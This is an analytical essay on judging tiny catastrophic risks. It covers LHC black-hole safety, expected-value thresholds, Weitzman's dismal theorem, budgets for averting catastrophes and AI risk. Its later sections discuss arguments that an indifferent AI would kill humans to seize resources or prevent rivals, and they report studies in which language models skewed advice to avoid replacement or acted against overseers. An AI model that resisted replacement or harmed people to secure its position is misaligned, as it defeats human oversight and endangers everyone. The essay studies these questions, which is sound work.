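In these arguments, the probabilities are given. In 2008, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, prepared to start its Large Hadron Collider, people argued over whether anyone could know such a probability at all. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the machine's proton collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that radiation directly. Critics feared that if the black holes were stable instead, one might settle inside the Earth and consume it.

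CERN's safety panel answered by pointing to cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth at even higher energies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that collisions at or above the collider's energy have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> times. This is equivalent to running the collider's entire programme about a hundred thousand times, and the Earth has survived.

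This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if they were moving fast. Neutral ones would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. If they could consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers still see very old ones.

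The panel had strong evidence that black holes posed no danger, but its conclusion that they posed "no conceivable danger" is literally false, because the physics could conceivably be wrong. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that an earlier CERN report, from 2003, relied on evaporation, while the 2008 report reached the same conclusion from cosmic rays instead. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee nevertheless called the new work a "proof".

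Physicists did not publish a probability for the disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the panel, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Even with 10<sup>30</sup> future lives at stake, a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup> gives an expected loss of one ten-billionth of a life, which is too small to matter.

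Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should use such a number directly. An expert's estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flawed argument alone adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times the report's estimate.

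One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny given to those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes even when they know lives are at stake. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had predicted only 4 to 8 megatons because they neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

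The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, also turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived cosmic rays. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years.

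In assessing the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety report's argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. Because a disaster could kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would still have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody could justify that figure without further argument, and they asked for more analysis than the safety report provided before the collider ran.

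This is the weakest part of their case. A mistake in a proof that a machine is safe does not make the machine dangerous, and most flawed arguments for safety probably concern things that are safe anyway. Still, they are right that the figure needs a defence. The best defence is a second, independent argument, since both would then have to fail. They credit much of this work to the physicists, who argue that black holes should decay, that stable ones should keep their charge and so stop inside the Earth, and that the existence of old stars rules out the rest.

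Ord and colleagues deny that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since without a known mechanism for disaster, dropping it is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than not dropping it. They also accept that some small probabilities can be calculated reliably, such as the odds of winning a lottery. But they leave the value of future generations out of the collider calculation. If 10<sup>30</sup> lives were at stake, the same limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require a risk below 10<sup>−27</sup>, and no human safety argument would be reliable enough to show that. Applying expected value to stakes of that size would therefore forbid almost any new experiment with a known mechanism for causing extinction, however good the evidence for its safety.

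### Judging by evidence instead

Another option is to set the threshold by evidence instead of probability. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) proposes that a person may ignore a possibility if it is highly abnormal, meaning that, given her evidence, it would need much more explanation than its absence. He develops this test in a later reply to critics, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

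Smith borrows an example from Balfour. A shopper can drive to either of two grocery shops, but one route passes closer to some diplomatic buildings. On that route she is slightly more likely to hit a car carrying an envoy, who then misses urgent negotiations, which leads to nuclear war. If she includes the war in her calculation, it could outweigh the shops' prices and the length of the drive. On Smith's view she may ignore it, because a nuclear war that started this way would need a great deal of explanation. She could ignore the possibility of the mugger's magic for the same reason.

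Unlike a low-probability threshold, the test does not allow someone to ignore a harm just because it is improbable. If a builder knows only that building materials release little radioactive radon on average, he must still consider the chance that one batch releases a lot, even if that chance is small. If inspectors have tested the batch and cleared it, he may ignore that chance, because a high level would then need explaining.

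Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that any such threshold can permit a plainly worse choice. An analyst might compare two playground paints that differ only in that one slightly raises the risk of cancer. If she ignores that risk, she has no reason to choose the safer paint. Smith answers that she could use expected utility to break ties. Lundgren and Stefánsson also insist that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks. Smith replies with the example of the shopper, where the possible harm is nuclear war, which is about as extreme as a risk can be.

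Splitting one risk into many small ones is a harder problem for Smith. Under his rules for abnormality, a group of possibilities is only as abnormal as its least abnormal member, however many members it has. Suppose inspectors clear ten thousand schools of radon, with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of error at each. Under his test, a ministry could ignore the possibility that at least one school is contaminated, although the chance is again about 9.5 percent. He also allows people to count abnormal possibilities if they wish, so the ministry could instead take the 9.5 percent seriously. That freedom suits a shopper better than a regulator, who must tell others what risks they may impose.

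An evidence threshold still works better against the mugger than a probability threshold, because nobody has to estimate the probability that he has magic powers. But both thresholds depend equally on the quality of the reasoning behind them. The designers of Castle Bravo had evidence for a yield of at most 8 megatons, and before the test they would have considered the actual yield of 15 abnormal. Ord and colleagues recommend having independent groups repeat the calculations, and having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

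## Can a society afford to avert every catastrophe?

Independent checks can make a risk estimate more trustworthy, but a government still has to decide how much to pay to reduce the risk. Under unlimited precaution, it would pay whatever prevention costs. Most economists would object that money spent on one danger is no longer available for schools, hospitals or other dangers. In 2009, however, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman derived something close to unlimited precaution from assumptions common in economics.

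### A price with no upper limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of it to people living about two centuries from now. The amount depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe could be, because the guarantee is worth more if those future people might be very poor. His "dismal theorem" is that under certain conditions this amount has no upper limit.

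Weitzman uses a standard formula to value the extra unit. If today's consumption is 1, the unit is worth C<sup>−η</sup> to someone who consumes C, where η (eta) measures risk aversion. If η is 2, the unit is worth four times as much to someone living on half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone living on a hundredth of it.

The price also depends on how probable each loss is. Even if growth follows a bell curve, researchers have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, and the true width may be greater than they think. Allowing for this gives them a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of a loss falls relatively slowly as its size increases. If they knew the width, extreme losses would be so improbable that they would hardly matter.

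The invented probabilities below show the difference this makes when η is 2. Each contribution to the price is the value of an extra unit multiplied by the probability that people will be that poor.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: contribution | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
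| 1/100 | 10,000 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1 in 64,000 | 0.16 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 10<sup>−21</sup> | 1 in 729,000 | 1.4 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 10<sup>−48</sup> | 10<sup>−40</sup> | 1 in 4,096,000 | 24 |

Only the first row matters with the thin tail, but with the fat tail each row contributes more than the one above it, so the total grows without limit as rows are added. More data would make the extreme losses less probable, but Weitzman shows that the total remains infinite after any finite number of observations.

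People die before their consumption reaches zero, so he adds a floor. He bases it on how much consumption a society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value of a statistical life, which governments use to price small risks of death. If η is 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption when that value is about 100 times yearly consumption per person, and about 0.1 percent when it is 1,000 times.

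Strictly, the theorem is that the price rises without limit as the value placed on civilization rises. For any fixed value the price is finite, but it may depend heavily on the floor on consumption. In the table, the fat-tail total is about 0.26 if consumption cannot fall below a hundredth of today's level, and about 26 if it can fall to a ten-thousandth.

Weitzman expected critics to suggest cutting off the tail. He answered that this would replace an infinite price with an arbitrary one, because the result would depend on where the analyst made the cut. He accepted a cut only where strong prior knowledge limited the total damage, and he thought nobody had such knowledge about the climate. He put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at about 5 percent, and of more than 20°C at 1 percent. These estimates drew on 22 studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change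 in 2007 and allowed for greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils. He admitted that the numbers were "most definitely not based on hard science", but argued that such vagueness is a reason to take small probabilities more seriously.

### The conditions it needs

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) explains that the probability distribution must have a fat tail, and people must be so averse to risk that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the price is finite.

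The condition on risk aversion has strange implications for other remote dangers. If η is 2 and there is no floor, having nothing is infinitely bad, like damnation in Pascal's wager. A government that took this literally would give up nearly everything to deflect an asteroid with one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of leaving everyone with nothing. It would do so even if it knew that probability exactly, so fat tails don't cause the problem. People who cross a road to buy a newspaper don't value their own survival this way. That is a good reason to doubt that the formula applies to people close to starvation, but it doesn't make extreme warming any less likely.

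Both men qualified their positions. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus, as quoted on the blog The Old Canard (2014), acknowledged that in many cases "the data speak softly or not at all" about how likely extreme events are. Weitzman's warning about arbitrary cutoffs therefore still holds despite the objection to his infinite price. An analyst who reports that a precaution isn't worth its cost should also report the worst outcome she allowed for.

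### Why good precautions can be too many

The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it can be a mistake for society to avert every catastrophe, even if analysts agree on a finite value for averting each one and that value always exceeds the cost.

In one of their examples, two disasters are certain to happen at a known future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up part of its consumption both today and at that date. With η at 2, it would give up 40 percent to prevent one disaster but only 60 percent to prevent both, because the first sacrifice leaves it poorer and makes a second hurt more. If preventing each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, preventing either one alone is worthwhile. Once society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33 percent of its remaining consumption, so it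 should stop there.

The threat of one disaster also has an opposite effect, making it more valuable to prevent the other. If only one were coming, people would give up just 33 percent to prevent it. When they face both, they expect the other disaster to leave them poorer, which makes the first loss more serious.

Martin and Pindyck's general model has many possible catastrophes that strike independently and can recur. For each one, w is the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to avert it, and τ (tau) is the share it would actually have to give up. They convert both into utility:

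B = (1 − w)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1

K = (1 − τ)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1

For η above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximizes

(1 + sum of B) / product of (1 + K),

which equals 1 if it averts nothing. The benefits add because averting a catastrophe removes that catastrophe's own contribution to the expected loss of utility. The costs multiply because each remedy takes a share of what the earlier ones left.

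For five identical catastrophes with w at 20 percent, τ at 15 percent and η at 2, B is 0.25 and K is about 0.176.

| Catastrophes averted | Value of the formula | Most that society would pay | What it has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.063 | 20.00% | 15.00% |
| 2 | 1.084 | 33.33% | 27.75% |
| 3 | 1.075 | 42.86% | 38.59% |
| 4 | 1.044 | 50.00% | 47.80% |
| 5 | 0.998 | 55.56% | 55.63% |

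Society should avert two of the five catastrophes and live with the risk of the other three. A third remedy would be worth 14.3 percent of the consumption that remains after the first two, but it costs 15 percent. Averting all five is slightly worse than averting none, although each remedy looks worth more than it costs when considered alone.

Remedies rarely cost 15 percent of everything people consume, but cheap ones cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of small catastrophes, each with w at 2 percent and τ at 1.5 percent. Society should avert 17 of them if η is 2, but only six if η is 4. Greater risk aversion (a higher η) reduces the number because people who dislike being poor also dislike becoming poor by paying for precautions. If η is 1, the ordinary test works and society can judge each remedy separately.

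A planner can't solve the problem by starting with the most valuable remedy and working down. In another of their examples, averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Averting each of two others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society can avert only one, it should choose the first, but its best plan overall is to avert only the other two. In general, a planner has to compare every possible combination, and with 20 catastrophes there are more than a million.

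A society cannot afford unlimited precaution because the list of conceivable catastrophes never ends. Even if averting each one cost only 1 percent of remaining consumption, averting 500 would leave people with less than 1 percent of what they consume now.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the formula to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. They convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, so a virus that kills 3.5 percent of the population counts as losing 17.5 percent of consumption. The percentages in the last two columns are the most society would pay to avert each danger if the other six remained.

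| Danger | Average interval | Average loss | Cost to avert | Avert if η = 2? | Avert if η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17.5% | 2% | Yes (15.9%) | Yes (30.9%) |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | No (4.8%) | Yes (18.0%) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | Yes (8.6%) | Yes (14.1%) |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | Yes (4.7%) | No (7.9%) |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | Yes (6.1%) | Yes (9.6%) |
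| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | Yes (5.1%) | No (8.2%) |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | No (1.1%) | No (2.0%) |

Each remedy is worth more than it costs, but society should buy only five of them if η, which measures risk aversion, is 2, and only four if η is 4. The climate remedy is included only at the higher η because a climate catastrophe would be rare but severe, and more risk-averse people give more weight to severe losses.

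The case against broad precaution is weaker in these figures than the theory might suggest. If η is 2, averting all seven catastrophes rather than none is as good as a permanent rise in consumption of about 27 percent. Averting all seven falls short of the best plan by only about 1 percent of consumption if η is 2, or about 2 percent if η is 4. A government that bought every remedy on this short list would waste some money but do far better than one that bought none.

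The choice between remedies also depends on disputed probabilities. One source put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years at about 50 percent, and others put it at about 5 percent. Martin and Pindyck roughly averaged the corresponding yearly rates. At the lower rate, averting nuclear terrorism would be worth 1.1 percent of consumption if η is 2, and 1.6 percent if η is 4. Both figures are well below the cost of 3 percent, so nuclear terrorism would drop off both lists.

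Some of the remedies overlap. Better surveillance would help against both kinds of terrorism, and the capacity to make vaccines quickly would help against both bioterrorism and a natural virus. Martin and Pindyck show how to treat dangers with a shared remedy as a single catastrophe, but they assign each of the seven its own cost. If one programme costing 3 percent stopped both kinds of terrorism, society would avert bioterrorism at no extra cost, even with η at 4. Judging each danger separately can therefore make precaution look more expensive than it is, as well as cheaper.

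The model does not cover human extinction, because every catastrophe in it leaves survivors whose economy keeps growing. Martin and Pindyck also leave out nuclear war and asteroid strikes, which they consider much less likely than the seven catastrophes they study. Their calculation works only if extreme losses are sufficiently improbable. With their own climate figures, it runs into Weitzman's problem when η is 5 or higher, because expected utility is then undefined.

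### A budget for AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

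But money may not remove the risk. Jones assumes that if society spends x, the remaining chance of extinction is

(1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αx</sup>,

where δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Society should spend until another dollar would be worth as much as ordinary consumption as it would in expected lives saved.

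His main case assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He also assumes that people have an η of 2 and care only about those now alive. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

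Jones then changes one assumption at a time. The yearly share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

He also ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and wide ranges for most of the other inputs. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1 percent of GDP on reducing the risk. The best amount was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs, but it was zero in 33 percent. This happens when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. For example, with the main case's other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1 percent would justify no spending. Jones therefore gets a cutoff for small risks without choosing in advance which risks to ignore, because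 below some level of risk the money does more good elsewhere.

The average of 8.1 percent depends heavily on the ranges Jones assumed. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so the risk in his main case is low by their standards. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 would consider it much too high. His assumption about what spending a year's GDP would achieve is even harder to defend, because nobody has tried safety work on that scale.

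The results stay finite because Jones counts extinction as the deaths of people now alive, plus at most one more generation. If he gave full weight to 10<sup>30</sup> future people, the best share of GDP to spend would approach 100 percent. He also mostly considers AI in isolation from other risks. Martin and Pindyck's reasoning implies that a society that already gave up 15.8 percent of its income to make AI safer should demand a better return from its next precaution.

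All this assumes that someone will build advanced AI. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) also reports how much extinction risk people should accept for the growth AI might bring. With η at 1, they should accept a 33 percent chance that it kills everyone, but with η at 2 or 3 they should accept 2 percent or less, because people then gain little from more consumption as they get richer. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the acceptable risk would rise to about 25 percent even with η at 3, since people who gave up AI to avoid extinction would still face other causes of death.

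## Would an AI with ordinary goals try to remove every possible rival?

Jones's budgets use the probability that AI kills everyone as an input. One of the main arguments for taking that possibility seriously starts from instrumental convergence. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to keep themselves running, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains this with a machine built to make paperclips. If the machine predicts that the world will contain fewer paperclips without it, it has a reason to avoid destruction, even if it has no survival instinct. It also has a reason to resist a change of goals, because a machine that no longer cares about paperclips will make fewer of them.

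In 2012, Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue means such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Removing everyone who might ever compete is a much more drastic step, so it needs a separate argument.

### Two routes to harm

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) gives two reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to humans would kill them. The first is that it could use the resources they depend on. Plants and animals contain energy, and if the AI took the sun's output for itself, the Earth would freeze. The second is that people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another. Even if humans alone were no threat to the first AI, a second one could be. Soares concludes that the AI had "better nip that problem in the bud".

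Only the rival route resembles the elimination form of unlimited precaution, because there the AI kills people for what they might do later, even if they own nothing it can use. On the resource route, people die whether or not they could ever build another computer.

In 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the rival argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They argue that a superintelligence would prefer humans not to create others, since it might have to share the universe's resources with a newcomer or might not survive the encounter. They add that this goal is urgent because humans, not the AI, decide when the next system appears. But they allow that the AI might reach a position so strong that no later rival could threaten it, and so would not need to stop humans from building one.

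Both versions rely on more than the conceivability of a rival. People who had built one superintelligence would have shown that they could do it, so there would be evidence for the threat. Soares also compares the AI's options, arguing that killing people would be easier than making everything the AI builds safe against whatever they create next. Instrumental convergence likewise gives a paperclip machine a reason to add security only as long as the security is worth more paperclips than the machine gives up for it.

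### Why plenty elsewhere is no protection

The usual objection to the resource route is that a powerful AI could leave the Earth alone because the universe is so large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to answer it. The model divides the universe into regions, and humans live in one of them. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use resources and others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value.

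Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that yields new resources from a region and pays back whatever it borrows, as solar panels eventually do. They prove three theorems about regions that offer one:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region and the cheap lunch fits with one of its best overall plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
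3. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

A toy universe made of bits illustrates the theorems. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose that humans live in one region of eight bits, and that the agent only wants 1s in a second region, where all eight bits start as 0s. If it leaves the humans' region alone, it can burn four of its own bits and turn the other four into 1s. If it burns the humans' bits instead, it can turn all eight of its own into 1s. The humans' region is therefore worth four points to it as fuel, and by the third theorem it would still burn bits there if it valued the region for its own sake at less than four points.

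An agent that cared about the humans' region would not necessarily be better for the humans. If it also valued 1s there, it would change the 0s or burn them, even if the humans liked the existing pattern.

The objection that resources are plentiful fails in this model because the agent can use both the asteroids and the Earth. It will leave the Earth alone only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields, or if the agent values the Earth enough as it is. Likewise, the agent will trade with humans as long as trade gets it more than force would, which may stop being true once it is much stronger than they are.

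But the yield could be small. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that an average square metre of the Earth's land receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10<sup>8</sup> joules in living matter, so burning all of that matter would supply about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent indifferent to living things would still take that energy, but one that cared slightly about them might not.

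The model also provides little information about rivals. Its agent is outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent its own destruction only crudely, and it can deal with other agents only if it already has a way to predict what they will do. The agent also always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. The theorems therefore support the resource route for an idealised agent, but the rival route still depends on informal argument.

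### When removal would pay

The rival argument becomes easier to assess as a condition. Let p be the amount by which removing humans would lower the probability of a harmful rival, and L the loss that such a rival would cause. Let C be the cost of removal, including the risk that the attempt fails, and V what humans are worth to the AI alive, whether as workers, as trading partners or for their own sake. Removing them is better than ignoring them only if

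pL > C + V.

Of these four quantities, unlimited precaution considers only L.

The AI could also guard against humans instead of ignoring them. If guarding costs M and leaves a probability q of a harmful rival, and removal would leave none, then removal is better than guarding only if

qL + M > C + V.

Suppose that the AI would lose half of everything it could achieve if a rival were built, that humans have a 10 percent chance of building one, and that the AI would lose 1 percent by removing humans. If humans are worth nothing to the AI, removing them is better than ignoring them, because ignoring them carries an expected loss of 5 percent. But if guarding them would take only 0.1 percent and reduce the chance of a rival to 0.1 percent, the total expected loss would be 0.15 percent, so guarding them would be better than removing them.

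In a footnote to his post, Soares argues that killing people sounds much easier than watching all of them closely enough to catch every attempt to build a rival, while they do their best to evade detection.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave very different figures in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would hardly affect what it could eventually reach. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every person would need little energy compared with what human bodies use.

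These figures can go into the second condition. Even if "seriously inconvenience" meant losing everything, the remaining expected loss would be at most a billionth of what the AI has, and guarding would add at most a trillionth. Including the resources the AI would gain by killing people, the total benefit of removal is about two billionths. Humans would survive if the AI valued them more than that. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Two billionths would be about $200,000 a year, which is less than a city zoo costs to run.

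A billionth can still be a lot. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies, it would be giving up one of them, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would want that galaxy too. So even if Christiano's figures are right, a completely indifferent AI might spare no one. The figures do show that a very slight preference, for or against human survival, would decide whether people survived, and he calls this the crux.

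Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he suspects it would then build an improved imitation of them rather than keep the originals. The agent that rearranges the humans' bits behaves in the same way. Christiano expects preferences to form more messily and knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would be totally indifferent to humans.

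Christiano doesn't find this very comforting. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, and most of the danger he describes comes from two exceptions to his own figures. One is a weak AI, which might kill many people while taking over, or might have no way to make sure they were no threat except by killing them. In the latter case, its M and q would both be high. The other is a war between AIs. A secure AI loses almost nothing by waiting a few days, but one at war could lose most of its resources to a faster enemy, so to win, it might take what humans need. Soares expects such wars to be short, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

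The rival argument is therefore strongest for an AI that can kill people but can't yet contain them. This fits the 2025 restatement, in which Yudkowsky and Soares warn that fear of a competitor might push a young AI to act too soon. The argument applies much less well to the superintelligence people usually picture, which can do almost anything and so could presumably contain people with little effort too.

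Human behaviour also suggests that containing a threat is often easier than eliminating it. Farmers fence in bulls, doctors vaccinate against diseases they can't eradicate, and nuclear inspectors count fuel rods to check that none are diverted to weapons. An AI that feared a competitor would likewise only have to take away people's ability to build one, without killing them. But humans have also exterminated threats when containing them was difficult and few people wanted them alive, as the English did with wolves. Soares makes a similar point about horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around.

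A contained population would still have lost control over its future, so survival isn't all that matters. Christiano says he cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilization, not only about whether people literally die.

### From useful to catastrophic

All of these calculations assume an AI that gives almost no weight to human lives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the standard arguments for instrumental convergence don't establish that an AI would be like this. He separates three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The third, and the only one that describes a catastrophe, is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

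Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

He directs most of his criticism at a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define an agent's power in a state s as

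Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent can collect if it acts as well as possible from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later under whichever reward function the agent turns out to have.

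Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent at least as much power under most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. They count "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six, so the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

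Thorstad first objects that this conjecture doesn't follow from the theorems. An agent can avoid shutdown without taking over the world, and removing humans could even reduce its options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

He then replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten-thirteenths of the possible reward assignments. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there and stay, so engineers would have an easy way to make them harmless. One could object that a clever agent would treat all ten states as equivalent, but that objection also undermines the original argument that most agents would avoid shutdown, which relied on counting states too.

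Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling rewards shows little about any particular agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two acts would describe a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, developers train an AI rather than picking its values at random from all possible assignments.

These objections are convincing about what the theorems prove, but Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that training will produce good enough values. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, refused on moral grounds. That shows the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but a good answer to a direct question is weak evidence of how a system would act when its own position was at stake. Thorstad also leaves the resource model largely unchallenged,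 discussing it only in a longer version of the paper. He, Benson-Tilsen and Soares might agree that an AI which cared enough about people would not strip the Earth, and disagree only about how likely developers are to build one.

### How current models treat rivals

Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to replacement, competition and scarcity. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was a deployed system and that a candidate with slightly better test scores might replace it, then asked for a recommendation. They also gave the same model the same scores but told it that it was the candidate. If a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, it had changed its advice to suit its position. The researchers didn't ask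 about survival directly because training can teach a model to deny that it cares.

They ran 1,000 such scenarios on 23 models. The share with this reversal ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40 percent for 13 models. Reversals were most common when the candidate was only slightly better, which left room for excuses such as the cost of switching.

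The prompt's wording also mattered. For one version of the model Qwen3-30B, the rate rose from 76.6 to 81.4 percent when the prompt mentioned a competitor, and fell to 67.9 percent when it described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one. A version that reasons before answering showed a similar rise, from 33.2 to 38.9 percent, but its results varied so much between runs that the rise could be due to chance. Instructions to accept replacement had a much larger effect, reducing the rate to 32.1 percent for the first version and 3.2 percent for the reasoning version.

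It isn't clear that any of this is self-preservation. A salesman who changes employers also changes which product he recommends, but not because he fears for his survival. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures choices, not motives. A low score can also mislead. When they used real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including weaker ones, so it may simply have been deferring. The models also only gave advice, and none had to harm a competitor to keep its place.

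*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews more dramatic tests, in which some models facing replacement acted against their overseers. The researchers had designed the situations to force hard choices, and they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

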